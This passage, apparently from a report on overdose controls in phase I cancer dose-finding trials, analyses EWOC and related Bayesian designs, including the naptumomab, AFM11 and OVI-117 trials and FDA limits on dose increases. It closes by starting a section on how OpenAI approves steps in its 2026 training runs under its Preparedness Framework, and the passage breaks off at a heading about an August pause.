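Many trials that failed under the cap alone succeeded under the first rule. Under the cap alone, patients accumulated at 100 mg, and a third of trials reached 45 patients before any dose met the conditions for an MTD, which were at least six patients at the dose and at least a 50% probability that its DLT rate was in the target range. Trials under the first rule needed four fewer patients on average but had about one more DLT each, judging by the number of patients at each dose and the true DLT rates.

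The rules exposed more patients to overly toxic doses when the drug was more toxic. For a drug with DLT rates of 29% at 100 mg and 48% at 200 mg, the average number of patients treated above 100 mg rose from 0.8 under the cap alone to 2.7 with the first rule and 4.2 with the third. The share of trials that chose 100 mg rose from 32% to 47% with the first rule and 46% with the third.

The gains shrank when Zhang and colleagues generated curves at random instead of choosing three. With one method of generating them, the BLRM with the cap alone found the right dose in 44.7% of trials, the first rule in 52.2%, and the third and fourth rules in 53.5%. With the other method, the first rule improved the success rate by five percentage points.

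The choice of target range matters at least as much. When the range narrowed to 20–30%, the original BLRM chose the right dose for the S-shaped drug in 18% of trials, and 80% ended without an MTD. The third rule raised the share of correct choices to 53%. The original design did poorly partly because the limit for an excessive rate had dropped from 33% to 30%, which made the same cap stricter, and partly because it was harder to collect enough evidence that a rate lay in so narrow a range.

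These simulations are good evidence that a 30% cap is too strict for some drugs, but they don't show that the remedy has to weigh underdosing against overdosing. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate a BLRM with a higher cap, or one whose cap rises as patients tolerate the drug. Either could have moved patients off 100 mg sooner while still letting investigators state the highest probability of overdose they accepted, which they can't do with an override.

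### A formula with its weights reversed

The role of α in the first rule needs care, because a later paper prints the rule differently. In the original, a smaller α makes escalation harder, as in EWOC. Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher (2024), in *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials*, give the condition as

(1 − α) × P(under) > α × P(over)

This swaps the weights. Suppose α is 0.25 and the current dose has a 20% probability of being in the under-dosing range and a 50% probability of being excessive. The original compares 0.05 with 0.375 and does not raise the dose, while the printed version compares 0.15 with 0.125 and raises it.

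The commentary in the same paper fits the original condition, which is the one to use. According to the commentary, a higher α makes escalation more likely, which is true of the original condition but false of the printed one. The paper also swaps the weights in EWOC's loss and concludes that EWOC penalises underdosing more heavily, the opposite of what Babb, Rogatko and Zacks intended.

The discrepancy makes the paper's comparison of designs hard to interpret. In simulated trials of up to 27 patients with nine dose levels, the BLRM with the first rule chose the right dose in 42% of trials on average, and a dose with a DLT rate above 33% in 36%. Changing α from 0.25 to 0.40 made almost no difference to either figure. If the simulations followed the printed formula, they tested a much more aggressive rule than the original, and the 36% is no evidence against the original rule.

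Nizzardo and colleagues propose their own remedy, a design that raises the estimated DLT rates when many patients have milder side effects. In simulations where these side effects became more common as the DLT rate rose, the share of trials that ended with a too-toxic dose fell to 25%, while the share that ended with the right one stayed at 43%. The idea is sensible, since a trial of 27 patients produces few DLTs and much of what clinicians see goes unused. However, they tuned the design on the same scenarios they used for the comparison, so its advantage may be smaller in a real trial.

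### How often investigators use such models

Model-based designs of all kinds spread slowly. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* reports that they made up 1.6% of phase I trials in 1991–2006 and 6.4% in 2012–2014. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, still describes the 3+3 as the most widely used rule-based design.

Nizzardo and colleagues list several reasons for clinicians' reluctance, including that many see the models as a black box and some worry that they will be unable to overrule a recommendation. The ceritinib investigators could overrule the model. So could the investigators in a trial that used the CRM, without a cap on overdose, to test rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours. Burnett and colleagues report that the rViscumin investigators gave one more patient 3,200 ng/kg instead of the recommended 4,000 because they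 wanted more data on blood concentrations.

The rViscumin trial also shows that a model can recalculate the DLT rate at every dose when a patient's record is corrected, which the 3+3 rule cannot do. The investigators started at 10 ng/kg and raised the dose after a single patient if side effects were absent or mild, so they reached 4,000 ng/kg with the eleventh patient, who had the first DLT. They later reclassified that side effect as not dose-limiting, and the statisticians updated the model. The trial ended after 37 patients with an MTD of 5,600 ng/kg. Without the correction, the investigators would have chosen a lower dose.

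## The naptumomab and AFM11 trials: patients who differ and harms that differ in severity

The caps described so far assume that all patients in a trial share one MTD, and they count every DLT the same, whether the patient recovers in a day or dies. Each of these simplifications caused trouble in a trial of a drug that directs the immune system against cancer. In the naptumomab trial, patients with kidney cancer had DLTs at almost twice the target rate, although the rate for the whole trial was below the target. In the AFM11 trial, one of the first two patients with a DLT died.

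### A separate MTD for each antibody level

Naptumomab estafenatox (ABR-217620) combines a tumour-binding antibody fragment with an altered bacterial toxin. The toxin activates T cells, which then attack the tumour. Some people already carry antibodies against such toxins, for example from past *Staphylococcus aureus* infections, and these antibodies can neutralise the drug. Eisen, Hedlund and colleagues (2014), in *Naptumomab Estafenatox*, explain that doctors had to adjust the doses of two earlier drugs of this kind to each patient's antibody level.

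Babb and Rogatko extended EWOC to make this adjustment for one of the earlier drugs, and Tighiouart and Rogatko describe how the naptumomab trial used the same method. The model adds a term for w, a characteristic that investigators measure before treatment:

logit P(DLT | x, w) = β0 + β1x + ηw

Setting the probability of a DLT to θ and solving for the dose gives an MTD that depends on w:

γ(w) = [logit(θ) − β0 − ηw] / β1

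If antibodies neutralise the drug, η is negative, and the MTD rises in a straight line with the antibody level. In an invented example, θ is 0.2 and the lowest dose is 1 µg/kg. At that dose, 10% of patients without antibodies have a DLT, and 2% of patients do at 200 pmol/ml, the highest antibody level expected in the trial. If the MTD is 50 µg/kg at the highest level, it is 33 µg/kg at half that level and 17 µg/kg for patients without antibodies.

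Each new patient's dose is the α-quantile of the posterior for γ(w) at that patient's antibody level. Two patients who enrol on the same day can therefore receive different doses with the same probability of overdose. All earlier results inform both doses, because β0, β1 and η are the same for every patient.

Tighiouart, Rogatko and a colleague simulated this method for trials with two kinds of patients. When the two kinds had different MTDs, a design that ignored the difference overdosed more patients. Running a separate trial for each kind made both MTD estimates less precise. When the MTDs were the same, adjusting for the irrelevant characteristic did little harm. It overdosed a few more patients if the MTD was low, but Tighiouart and Rogatko considered the difference unimportant in practice.

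### The predictor left out of the naptumomab trial

The investigators set θ at 0.2 and allowed doses from 1 to 100 µg/kg. The cap rose from 25% to 50% during the trial. Six of the 39 patients (15.4%) had a DLT. The estimated MTD hardly changed with the antibody level, which suggested that the designers had succeeded in making the drug harder to neutralise.

The model did not include cancer type. The trial began with lung cancer patients, and an amendment later admitted patients with kidney and pancreatic cancer. Four of the 11 kidney cancer patients (36.4%) had a DLT, compared with two of the other 28 patients (7%). Tighiouart and Rogatko concluded that the kidney cancer patients had been overdosed and the others underdosed.

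A model that ignores cancer type estimates one MTD for the mixture of patients, and the cap limits the probability of exceeding that dose. According to Eisen and colleagues, the investigators eventually recommended 15 µg/kg a day for kidney cancer and 22 µg/kg for the other two cancers. If these were the true MTDs, a common dose of 18 µg/kg would overdose every kidney cancer patient and underdose everyone else. The 25% in the original cap was already an average over the drugs that the prior allows, and here it also became an average over patients whose risks differed.

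The evidence for the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. If DLTs were unrelated to cancer type, the chance of four or more of the six occurring in kidney patients would be about 4%. But this calculation ignores dose, and the kidney patients joined later, when doses may have been higher. Tighiouart and Rogatko's model, which accounts for dose, gave a 95% interval for the effect of cancer type of −4.6 to 0.6 on the logit scale. This means the odds of a DLT in lung and pancreatic patients were between 1% and 180% of the odds in kidney patients at the same dose. Blood tests support a real difference. Eisen and colleagues report that the drug reached similar concentrations in patients with all three cancers, but levels of interleukin-2, a signal of T-cell activation, rose more in kidney patients.

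The antibody level mattered in a later trial of 513 patients with kidney cancer, though it had earlier seemed unimportant. That trial recruited in other countries, and patients in some of them had much higher antibody levels, which predicted that they would get too little of the drug. Adding naptumomab to the standard treatment, interferon, did not prolong survival overall. It appeared to do so in patients with low levels of both the antibody and an inflammatory protein, but this was an exploratory analysis, and two of the four people who reported it worked for the drug's developer. Most phase I patients had low antibody levels, so the phase I trial provided little information about patients with high ones.

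Adjusting for one characteristic is easy, but investigators have to choose it before they know which ones matter. They cannot adjust for every characteristic, because six DLTs are too few to estimate many separate effects. Patients with the same cancer and antibody level can still tolerate very different doses.

### The AFM11 trial

AFM11 is an antibody that binds to both T cells and CD19, a protein on B cells, so that the T cells kill the B cells. The German company Affimed developed it and tested it in two phase I trials, one in lymphoma and one in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. *Safety of AFM11 in the treatment of patients with B-cell malignancies* (Topp, Dlugosz-Danecka and colleagues, 2023) reports on both trials.

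The leukaemia trial began with very small groups and then followed the 3+3 rule, without using EWOC. Patients received a continuous infusion for two weeks, at about a third of the full dose in the first week. The last column of the table gives the side effects that Norris (2020) counted in *Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial*.

| Cohort | Patients | First week (ng/kg) | Second week (ng/kg) | Patients with side effects |
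|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | one, grade 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 20 | one, grade 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 60 | one, grade 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 180 | one, grade 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 130 | 400 | one, grade 3; one, fatal |

The full dose roughly tripled from each cohort to the next, except at the last step, when it rose about 2.2-fold. Two patients in cohort 6 had a DLT during the first week, at 130 ng/kg. One developed a cognitive disorder, recovered after a pause and resumed treatment at a lower dose. The other had respiratory and cardiac arrests, and died two days later after another cardiac arrest. The third patient tolerated both 130 and 400 ng/kg.

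Topp and colleagues attribute the arrests to the drug, although they list none of the deaths during the study as related to it. Affimed halted both trials. MDedge's *Phase 1 NHL, ALL trials placed on clinical hold* (2018) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the hold formal on 12 October 2018. The company later abandoned the drug.

The 130 ng/kg dose was an escalation because it was more than double any dose previously given in a patient's first week. The five patients in cohort 5 had already received 180 ng/kg, but only after a week at 60.

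### Learning from mild side effects

Norris asked what the first five cohorts could have told the investigators about the sixth. His model gives each patient a personal threshold for every grade of toxicity, not only for a DLT. The grade 3 thresholds vary between patients, and their logarithms follow a bell curve. Within one patient, the thresholds are evenly spaced by a ratio r:

threshold for grade g = r^(g − 3) × threshold for grade 3

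If r is 1.4, a patient who has a grade 3 side effect at 100 ng/kg would have a grade 1 side effect at 51 ng/kg, grade 2 at 71, grade 4 at 140 and grade 5 (death) at 196.

This makes mild side effects informative. One patient in cohort 3 had a grade 2 side effect at 20 ng/kg. A model that counts only DLTs would record that this patient's threshold is above 20, whereas Norris's model, with r at 1.4, places it between 20 and 28. The side effect therefore counts as evidence that higher doses are dangerous rather than safe, and the model also uses it to estimate the risk of death, even though nobody has died yet.

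After the first five cohorts, the median patient's grade 3 threshold was about 175 ng/kg, and the posterior median of r was 1.4. Norris calculated that each patient entering cohort 6 would face a risk of death above 16%, even at the starting dose of 130 ng/kg. In a cohort of three, the chance of at least one death would be roughly 40%.

A ratio of 1.4 would also make the dose steps dangerous. If a patient's dose were just too low to cause any symptom, tripling it would take the patient past the thresholds for grades 1 to 4. Norris therefore thinks the threefold steps would have been too large even if all patients had been alike.

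### How far to trust the 16%

The estimate depends heavily on how much patients differ. Norris summarised this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the thresholds divided by their mean. He centred his prior for it on 0.5, but the data moved the estimate above 1. With each unknown set at its posterior median, a dose of 130 ng/kg would kill patients whose grade 3 threshold is below 66 ng/kg, which is 13% of them. With the same median threshold and the same r, but a coefficient of variation of 0.5, only 2% would die. Norris's figure is higher than 13% because it also averages over the uncertainty in these values.

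Much of the apparent variation comes from one patient in cohort 1, who had a grade 2 side effect at 2 ng/kg. The model estimates this patient's grade 3 threshold at about 2.6 ng/kg, but its posterior medians imply that fewer than one patient in 100,000 would have a threshold that low. Either the bell curve fits these patients badly or something other than the dose caused the side effect.

The only severe side effect before cohort 6 is also in doubt. Norris took the data from a 2018 conference presentation and counted a grade 3 event at 180 ng/kg, but Topp and colleagues report no DLTs before cohort 6. Without the grade 3 event, the estimated risk would presumably have been lower.

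Norris wrote his analysis, a working paper, knowing that a patient had died. He had argued in earlier papers that dose-escalation trials are inherently unsafe, and he discloses that he runs a consultancy offering methods like the one in the paper. He acknowledges that his model makes strong assumptions because the data are so sparse. The model also doesn't account for how long patients had been on the drug. If a week at a low dose made patients more tolerant, their personal thresholds would have risen during treatment, which the model cannot represent.

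The prior also doesn't reflect how rarely toxicity kills patients in phase I trials. A prior that did would have produced an estimate below 16%.

On the other hand, Norris had no access to the results of the lymphoma trial, which were still unpublished. In that trial, both patients who received 30 ng/kg over 48 hours had DLTs affecting the nervous system. Their disease and infusion schedule differed, so the doses are not directly comparable, but these results suggest a greater danger. The 16% is best read as a sign that the risk in cohort 6 was much higher than normal, rather than as a measurement of that risk.

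### What a 25% cap would have allowed

Norris did not apply EWOC to the trial, but his results allow a rough calculation. With θ at one third, the MTD lies 0.431 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve of grade 3 thresholds. The posterior medians before cohort 6 put the middle at 5.167 on the log scale and the standard deviation at 0.866, so the MTD is

exp(5.167 − 0.431 × 0.866) ≈ 121 ng/kg

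The starting dose of 130 ng/kg is above this estimate, so its probability of being an overdose was slightly more than one half, and a 25% cap would have ruled it out. With the uncertainty in the median threshold taken into account, the highest dose under the cap would have been around 95 ng/kg.

This calculation uses Norris's model, which includes side effects that a standard EWOC model would have left out. An EWOC design that counted DLTs as Topp and colleagues did would have recorded none in 14 patients, so it might well have allowed 130.

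It is hard to judge what patients would have lost if escalation had stopped at a lower dose. They were very ill, with a median survival of 53 days. Three patients responded to AFM11, one each in cohorts 4, 5 and 6, so there is no sign that a response required the highest dose.

### Why a cap on DLTs does not cap deaths

Even a dose of 95 ng/kg would have carried about a 7% risk of death under the same posterior medians. EWOC limits the probability that the DLT rate exceeds θ, but it doesn't limit how many of those DLTs are fatal, which depends on how close together the thresholds for different grades are.

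At the estimated MTD of 121 ng/kg, one patient in three would have a DLT whatever the value of r. About 0.15% of patients would die at that dose if r were 3 (the middle of Norris's prior), about 2% if r were 2, and about 11% if r were 1.4. Investigators who recorded only whether each patient had a DLT could not distinguish these three possibilities.

The usual precaution is to choose a lower θ when the expected DLT could be fatal. With θ at 0.1 and r at 1.4, the MTD of AFM11 would be about 58 ng/kg, and the risk of death at that dose would be about 2%. This reduces the risk, but investigators have to know in advance that the drug's toxicities can kill, and they would halve the dose for every patient, including those who could tolerate far more. The patient who died probably had a grade 3 threshold near 50 ng/kg, according to Norris's full analysis, while another patient in the same cohort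 tolerated 400 ng/kg.

For this reason Norris favours titration, in which doctors start each patient on a low dose and raise it according to that patient's own reactions. The AFM11 trial did this to a limited extent, with a lower dose in the first week. But titration protects a patient only if mild symptoms appear in time to stop the next increase and the first dose is low enough, which it was not for the patient who died.

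### Designs that use toxicity grades

EWOC can also take milder side effects into account. Tighiouart, Cook-Wiens and Rogatko, in *Escalation with Overdose Control using Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, sort patients into three groups by their worst side effect: grade 0 or 1, grade 2, and grade 3 or 4, which counts as a DLT. Their model has two curves with a common slope:

logit P(grade 2 or worse | x) = η1 + βx

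logit P(DLT | x) = η2 + βx

At any given dose, a lower MTD makes a grade 2 side effect more likely relative to a milder result. A grade 2 side effect therefore shifts the posterior for the MTD downwards compared with a grade 0 or 1 result. Tighiouart and colleagues prove that, with a fixed cap, the next patient then receives a lower dose than after the milder result. The dose still cannot rise after a DLT or fall after a patient with nothing worse than grade 1. Their theorem does not establish whether the dose can fall after a grade 2 side effect. Strict coherence would forbid this because the patient had no DLT, but few clinicians would object to it.

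The simulated trials each had 30 patients, with θ at 0.33 and a cap of 25%. The graded design helped most when the MTD was near the bottom of the dose range and 80% of patients had a side effect of grade 2 or worse at the lowest dose. The share of trials in which more than 40% of patients had a DLT fell from 7.5% under ordinary EWOC to 2.9%.

The extra caution made the estimates less accurate for some drugs. When the MTD was 70% of the way up the range and grade 2 side effects were equally common, the estimate fell within a tenth of the range of the true MTD in 49.1% of ordinary EWOC trials and 37.1% of graded trials. That 12-point drop is substantial for a trial whose purpose is to find the MTD, though Tighiouart and colleagues call the loss of efficiency very marginal.

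In *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024) apply a more flexible version to a trial of DZ-002, a drug for advanced solid tumours and lymphoma. They believe this is the first real trial to combine graded toxicities with a continuous range of doses. The first patient receives 0.8 mg/kg. If that patient has no side effect above grade 1, the second receives 1.6 mg/kg, but after a grade 2 side effect the second receives 1.2 mg/kg. In all nine simulated scenarios of this trial, the DLT rate was lower with the graded model than with a model that ignored grade 2 side effects, by up to 3 percentage points. The graded model also estimated the MTD with less average bias. About 12 of the planned 20 patients had enrolled when the paper appeared.

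Both versions use mild side effects as a warning, but neither separates severe toxicity from life-threatening toxicity, so a grade 4 reaction lowers the next dose as much as a grade 3. Other models distinguish between the grades. Norris discusses one by Van Meter and colleagues in which a patient passes through each grade on the way to the next, and each grade has its own probability of being the last. In another, by Bekele and Thall, doctors' opinions help set the distances between grades before the trial begins.

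With a model of this kind, investigators could add a second cap, for example a 25% limit on the probability that a dose kills more than 1% of patients. But a trial that is going well has no deaths from which to estimate that risk, so the estimate depends on mild side effects and on an assumption about how quickly they become severe. For AFM11, changing that assumption from r = 1.4 to r = 3 changed the estimated risk at the MTD by a factor of about 75.

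The DZ-002 trial has a simpler safeguard that needs no such assumption. The FDA does not allow the dose to more than double in one step. After a first patient without a grade 2 side effect, EWOC recommends a dose much higher than 1.6 mg/kg, but this would exceed the limit, so the second patient receives 1.6 mg/kg.

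## The OVI-117 protocol: fixed limits on each increase

The DZ-002 trial combined EWOC with the FDA's limit on each increase, but in June 2012 the FDA had rejected an EWOC design outright for another drug, OVI-117. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) describes the rejection and uses simulations to argue against it. Rogatko and his co-author Tighiouart helped develop EWOC, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

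OVI-117 blocks thymidylate synthase, an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. The protocol called for 30 patients with advanced solid tumours to receive it intravenously once a week for three weeks of every four. The target toxicity rate θ was 33%, and EWOC could choose any dose between 130 and 3,500 mg/m². The FDA set these conditions:

- The protocol had to state the amount of drug at each dose level.
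- Investigators could treat one patient per level only until the first grade 2 side effect that the drug might have caused. From then on, at least three patients had to receive each level, including the one where the side effect occurred.
- No increase could exceed 100%.
- After the first grade 2 side effect, no increase could exceed 50%.
- If 33% or more of the patients at a level had DLTs, the dose could not rise, "even if the model recommends it".

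EWOC with fixed dose levels and a few extra restrictions could have met all the conditions. But according to Rogatko and colleagues, the FDA rejected EWOC and imposed accelerated titration, a variant of the 3+3 rule. Single patients receive rapidly rising doses until the first grade 2 side effect, and groups of three then follow the 3+3 rule in smaller steps. Rogatko and colleagues objected that the FDA had already approved several EWOC trials with a continuous dose range and one patient per dose, including the naptumomab trial. The dispute was only about dosing. RTTNews' *US FDA Grants Approval For OncoVosta's L-nucleoside Conjugate Drug Candidate* reports that the FDA approved the application to test OVI-117 in people.

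### What a cap on probability leaves open

Rogatko and colleagues quote the FDA's conditions but not any reasons for them. The best argument for the conditions is that a cap on the probability of overdose does not limit how far the dose can rise in one step. If the MTD is equally likely to lie anywhere in the protocol's range and α is 0.25, the second patient receives a dose a quarter of the way up the range, about 970 mg/m². This is 7.5 times the first dose, and, as in the fluorouracil trial, the first patient's result would not have influenced the size of the step.

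The 970 is calculated from the dose range, not stated in the protocol. Rogatko and colleagues don't say which prior the protocol used. Anyone judging the FDA's decision would need to check it, because a prior that favoured low MTDs would have given a smaller step.

Even investigators who know nothing about the MTD can express their ignorance in more than one way. In the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, the agency warns that a prior meant to be neutral can imply unintended beliefs on another scale. Suppose the investigators spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the dose, so that the MTD is as likely to lie between 130 and 260 mg/m² as between 1,300 and 2,600. The second dose is then

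130 × (3,500 / 130)^0.25 ≈ 296 mg/m²

Under this prior, a dose of 970 would have a 61% probability of being an overdose. Both priors use the same range and cap, and no patient's result yet favours either, but one permits a dose more than three times as high as the other.

With a flat prior, the second dose also depends on the top of the dose range. Raising the top from 3,500 to 7,000 mg/m² would raise the second dose from 970 to about 1,850 mg/m². A 100% limit on increases would cap it at 260 mg/m², whatever the prior or the range.

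The FDA's limits also respond to grade 2 side effects, which standard EWOC treats the same as no side effects. Norris estimated a ratio of 1.4 between grades for AFM11. At that ratio, doubling a dose just too low to cause symptoms would take the patient past the grade 3 threshold, while a 50% increase would take them past the grade 2 threshold but not the grade 3 one. Doubling can still be dangerous, but the limit rules out a sevenfold increase without relying on a model.

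### The simulated reply

Rogatko and colleagues compared two versions of EWOC with six versions of accelerated titration. One EWOC version counted only DLTs, and the other, the graded design, also used grade 2 side effects. Both had 30 patients per trial and a fixed cap of 25%. The six accelerated titration versions combined two starting doses with three pairs of increases: the FDA's 100% followed by 50%, 96% followed by 40%, and 69% followed by 30%. The second figure in each pair applied once a patient had a side effect of grade 2 or worse. The accelerated titration trials could enrol up to 62 patients.

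The simulated doses ran from 0 to 1. The true MTD was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7, and 20%, 50% or 80% of patients had a side effect of grade 2 or worse at the lowest dose. Combining the three MTDs with the three side-effect rates gave nine scenarios, each with 1,000 simulated trials per design.

In every scenario, both versions of EWOC gave a larger share of patients a dose within 15% of the true MTD than any version of accelerated titration did. Their final estimates of the MTD were also more accurate when the true value was 0.5 or 0.7, but the designs had similar accuracy when it was 0.1. Rogatko and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other dose-toxicity curves that did not match EWOC's model. EWOC still did better overall, though all the designs did worse when the curve was flat.

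The safety results are less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The DLT rate averaged 22.8% across the trials of accelerated titration. With EWOC, it was usually slightly below 33%, and it never exceeded 34% in scenarios where the curve matched the model. So accelerated titration caused fewer DLTs in most scenarios, and Rogatko and colleagues conclude only that EWOC is safer "under some scenarios".

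The lower DLT rate also helps explain why accelerated titration missed the MTD. Rogatko and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 3+3-type designs selected doses with expected DLT rates of 19% to 29%. Such a design will look biased in a simulation that defines the right dose as the one with a 33% rate. A regulator who preferred a rate nearer 20% could reasonably see some of this bias as a safety margin. A fairer test would have lowered θ until EWOC caused about as many DLTs as accelerated titration, then compared how many patients each design underdosed.

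Two other features of the simulations favour EWOC. Many trials of accelerated titration were short, some with only five patients, so a larger share of their patients received the low starting doses. The simulations also applied the percentage increases to the 0-to-1 scale instead of to milligrams. If 0 stands for 130 mg/m² and 1 for 3,500, a starting dose of 0.01 is 164 mg/m², and doubling it to 0.02 gives 197, an increase of only 20%. A trial that starts at 0.01 and doubles each time first passes the middle of the range with its seventh patient, whereas doubling the actual dose from 130 mg/m² would pass it with the fifth.

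### Doubling a dose that is already at the MTD

Accelerated titration failed badly when the starting dose and the true MTD were both 0.1, with an average DLT rate close to 50%. All three versions with that starting dose raised the second patient's dose well above the MTD, and the FDA's version doubled it to 0.2. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues explain in *FDA and Innovative Designs*, an earlier version of the reply, that if that patient had a side effect of grade 2 or worse, two more patients received the same dose. The FDA presumably meant the requirement for three patients at the first level with such a side effect as a precaution, but here it exposed more people to a dose that was too high.

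But the simulations exaggerate how often this would happen, because in them the first patient never has a side effect above grade 1. At the MTD, a third of first patients would have a DLT, and others would have a grade 2 side effect. Either would end the accelerated phase at once, so the second patient would receive 0.1 again instead of 0.2. In three of the nine scenarios, 80% of patients had a side effect of grade 2 or worse even at the lowest dose, so at most one in five first patients would avoid one.

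The same assumption helps EWOC by removing the trials that a DLT in the first patient would have stopped. EWOC also started at 0, below the MTD, so it was never tested with a starting dose already at the limit.

EWOC did not protect the second patient better in this scenario either. With a flat prior and a 25% cap, it gave that patient a dose of 0.25, higher than the 0.2 under the FDA's increases. The risk at these doses depends on the DLT rate at the lowest dose, which Rogatko and colleagues set at 2% in one of their alternative curves and 12.6% in another. The second patient's chance of a DLT would be 98% at a dose of 0.25 and 92% at 0.2 under the first curve, and 76% and 63% under the second.

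EWOC's average DLT rate stayed on target because the dose fell after an early DLT, and most of the 30 patients then received doses closer to the MTD. Its advantage here was that it corrected an excessive dose increase quickly, whereas the FDA's limits were meant to prevent such an increase.

### Using both limits

Rogatko and colleagues did not simulate the obvious compromise of adding the FDA's limits to EWOC. Each patient would receive the highest dose that satisfied both the cap and the maximum increase. The cap would still hold, because lowering a dose cannot raise the probability that it exceeds the MTD.

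The table shows what this would mean for OVI-117 if no patient had a side effect above grade 1. The figures are rough calculations with a 25% cap and flat priors for the MTD and for the DLT rate at 130 mg/m².

| Patient | Highest dose under the cap (mg/m²) | Double the previous dose (mg/m²) | Dose given (mg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 970 | 260 | 260 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 520 | 520 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
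| 5 | 1,440 | 2,080 | 1,440 |

The doubling limit determines the dose for the second, third and fourth patients, and the cap determines it from the fifth onward. The trial passes 1,000 mg/m² with the fourth patient, only one patient later than it would with the cap alone. This short delay is worth accepting to avoid a 7.5-fold increase. The delay would be even smaller if the prior were spread evenly over the logarithm of the dose, because the cap alone would then allow the second patient only 296 mg/m².

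Escalation is much slower if mild side effects appear early. Suppose the first patient has a grade 2 side effect at 130 mg/m². Under the FDA's conditions, at least three patients then receive each level, and each level is at most 50% above the last. The trial passes through 130, 195, 293, 439 and 658 mg/m² before it reaches 987 with the 16th patient, more than halfway through a trial of 30. If the MTD is 2,000 mg/m², the first 15 patients all receive less than a third of it. The 50% limit and the groups of three therefore slow escalation far more than the ban on more than doubling does, especially for a drug that often causes mild side effects well below its MTD.

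Combining a cap with a step limit can also raise the dose right after a DLT. EWOC with a fixed cap never does this, but the proof assumes that each patient receives the highest dose the cap allows, and a step limit can keep the dose far below that. In the OVI-117 example, the second patient receives 260 mg/m² although the cap would allow 970. If this patient has a DLT, the highest dose under the cap falls to about 600, which is still more than twice 260, so the combined rule would double the dose to 520.

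The FDA's last condition prevents this. One DLT in one patient is a rate of 100%, so the dose cannot rise, regardless of the model's output. A design with a step limit needs this condition, even though it may look redundant because EWOC is coherent.

A later trial, described in *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022), combined all three kinds of protection. It tested niraparib, an approved cancer drug, with an experimental drug called M1774, in 20 possible combinations of doses and schedules. Investigators could move up only to a combination whose probability of having a DLT rate above 35% was below a set limit. They could not more than double the dose of M1774, or raise the dose of either drug after any patient in a group had a DLT. The FDA and its British counterpart reviewed the design, and the trial began enrolling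 patients.

Mozgunov and colleagues simulated this design in 20 scenarios with up to 48 patients per trial. On average, 28% of patients had a DLT, and 68% of trials ended with a combination whose DLT rate was in the target range of 20% to 35%. For the 3+3 rule, the figures were 37% and 47%, though those trials averaged only 11 to 21 patients. A design with such restrictions can therefore perform well, but the simulations provide little evidence about the doubling limit itself, because it would rarely have applied. M1774 came in doses of 30, 60, 90, 130 and 180 mg, and the trial started at 90, so even going straight to the highest dose would only have doubled it. The closely spaced levels largely served the purpose of a step limit, which is one argument for the FDA's insistence on named levels in the OVI-117 protocol.

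### Overdose limits in current guidance

The FDA has not made the OVI-117 conditions a general rule for Bayesian trials. Its 2026 draft guidance lists several Bayesian designs for finding the MTD, including the CRM and the BLRM, and cites Tighiouart and Rogatko's review of EWOC. It sets no limit on the probability of overdose or the size of a dose increase. However, the guidance is not binding and mainly concerns trials that test whether a drug is safe and effective, so reviewers may still ask for limits on each increase.

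Some of the FDA's general advice applies to the OVI-117 dispute. The agency asks sponsors to specify and justify the prior in the protocol and to test how much the results depend on it. It notes that designs are generally more sensitive to the prior when the sample is small. The second patient in a phase I trial is an extreme case, because the prior almost entirely determines that patient's dose. For complex designs, the agency also wants comparisons with simpler alternatives. A sponsor proposing EWOC could provide simulations like those Rogatko and colleagues ran, but should also report the largest early dose increase and how it changes under other reasonable priors.

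The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials addresses speed more directly. As quoted in stat-wiki's *Phase 1/2 Dose-Finding Designs*, it tells sponsors to consider "the speed of escalation" when they choose a rule for raising the dose. That leaves the acceptable speed to be settled for each trial.

In its 2021 *Determination Letter*, the FDA also found the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) fit for use in phase I trials. Its statistical review adds that this does not preclude other methods. BOIN moves between named dose levels one at a time, and its cap is much weaker than EWOC's. According to MD Anderson, the cancer centre where BOIN's co-developer Ying Yuan works, the design by default eliminates a dose only when the probability that its DLT rate exceeds the target is above 95%.

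With a flat prior and a target of 30%, two DLTs in three patients give a probability of about 92% that the dose's DLT rate is above the target. This is below the 95% BOIN requires to discard a dose, so BOIN would lower the dose for the next patients but could return to it later. *Joint TITE-CRM* describes a design with a similar 95% rule and a ban on giving more than twice the highest dose tried so far. Designs like these discard a dose only after strong evidence that it is too toxic, and they rely on small steps to protect patients before that evidence exists. EWOC applies its cap before anyone has taken the dose, when the probability depends most on the prior, so a separate limit on the increase is most useful then.

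## OpenAI's training runs in 2026: how the next step is approved now

Developers of the most capable AI models also take steps whose danger they can only partly judge in advance. In 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its training over safety concerns, later restarted them, and published some of its reasons.

A training run is a long computation in which a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software tools, so a model can cause harm during training.

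A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during its development too. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

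According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't express this standard as a probability.

### The August pause and the restart

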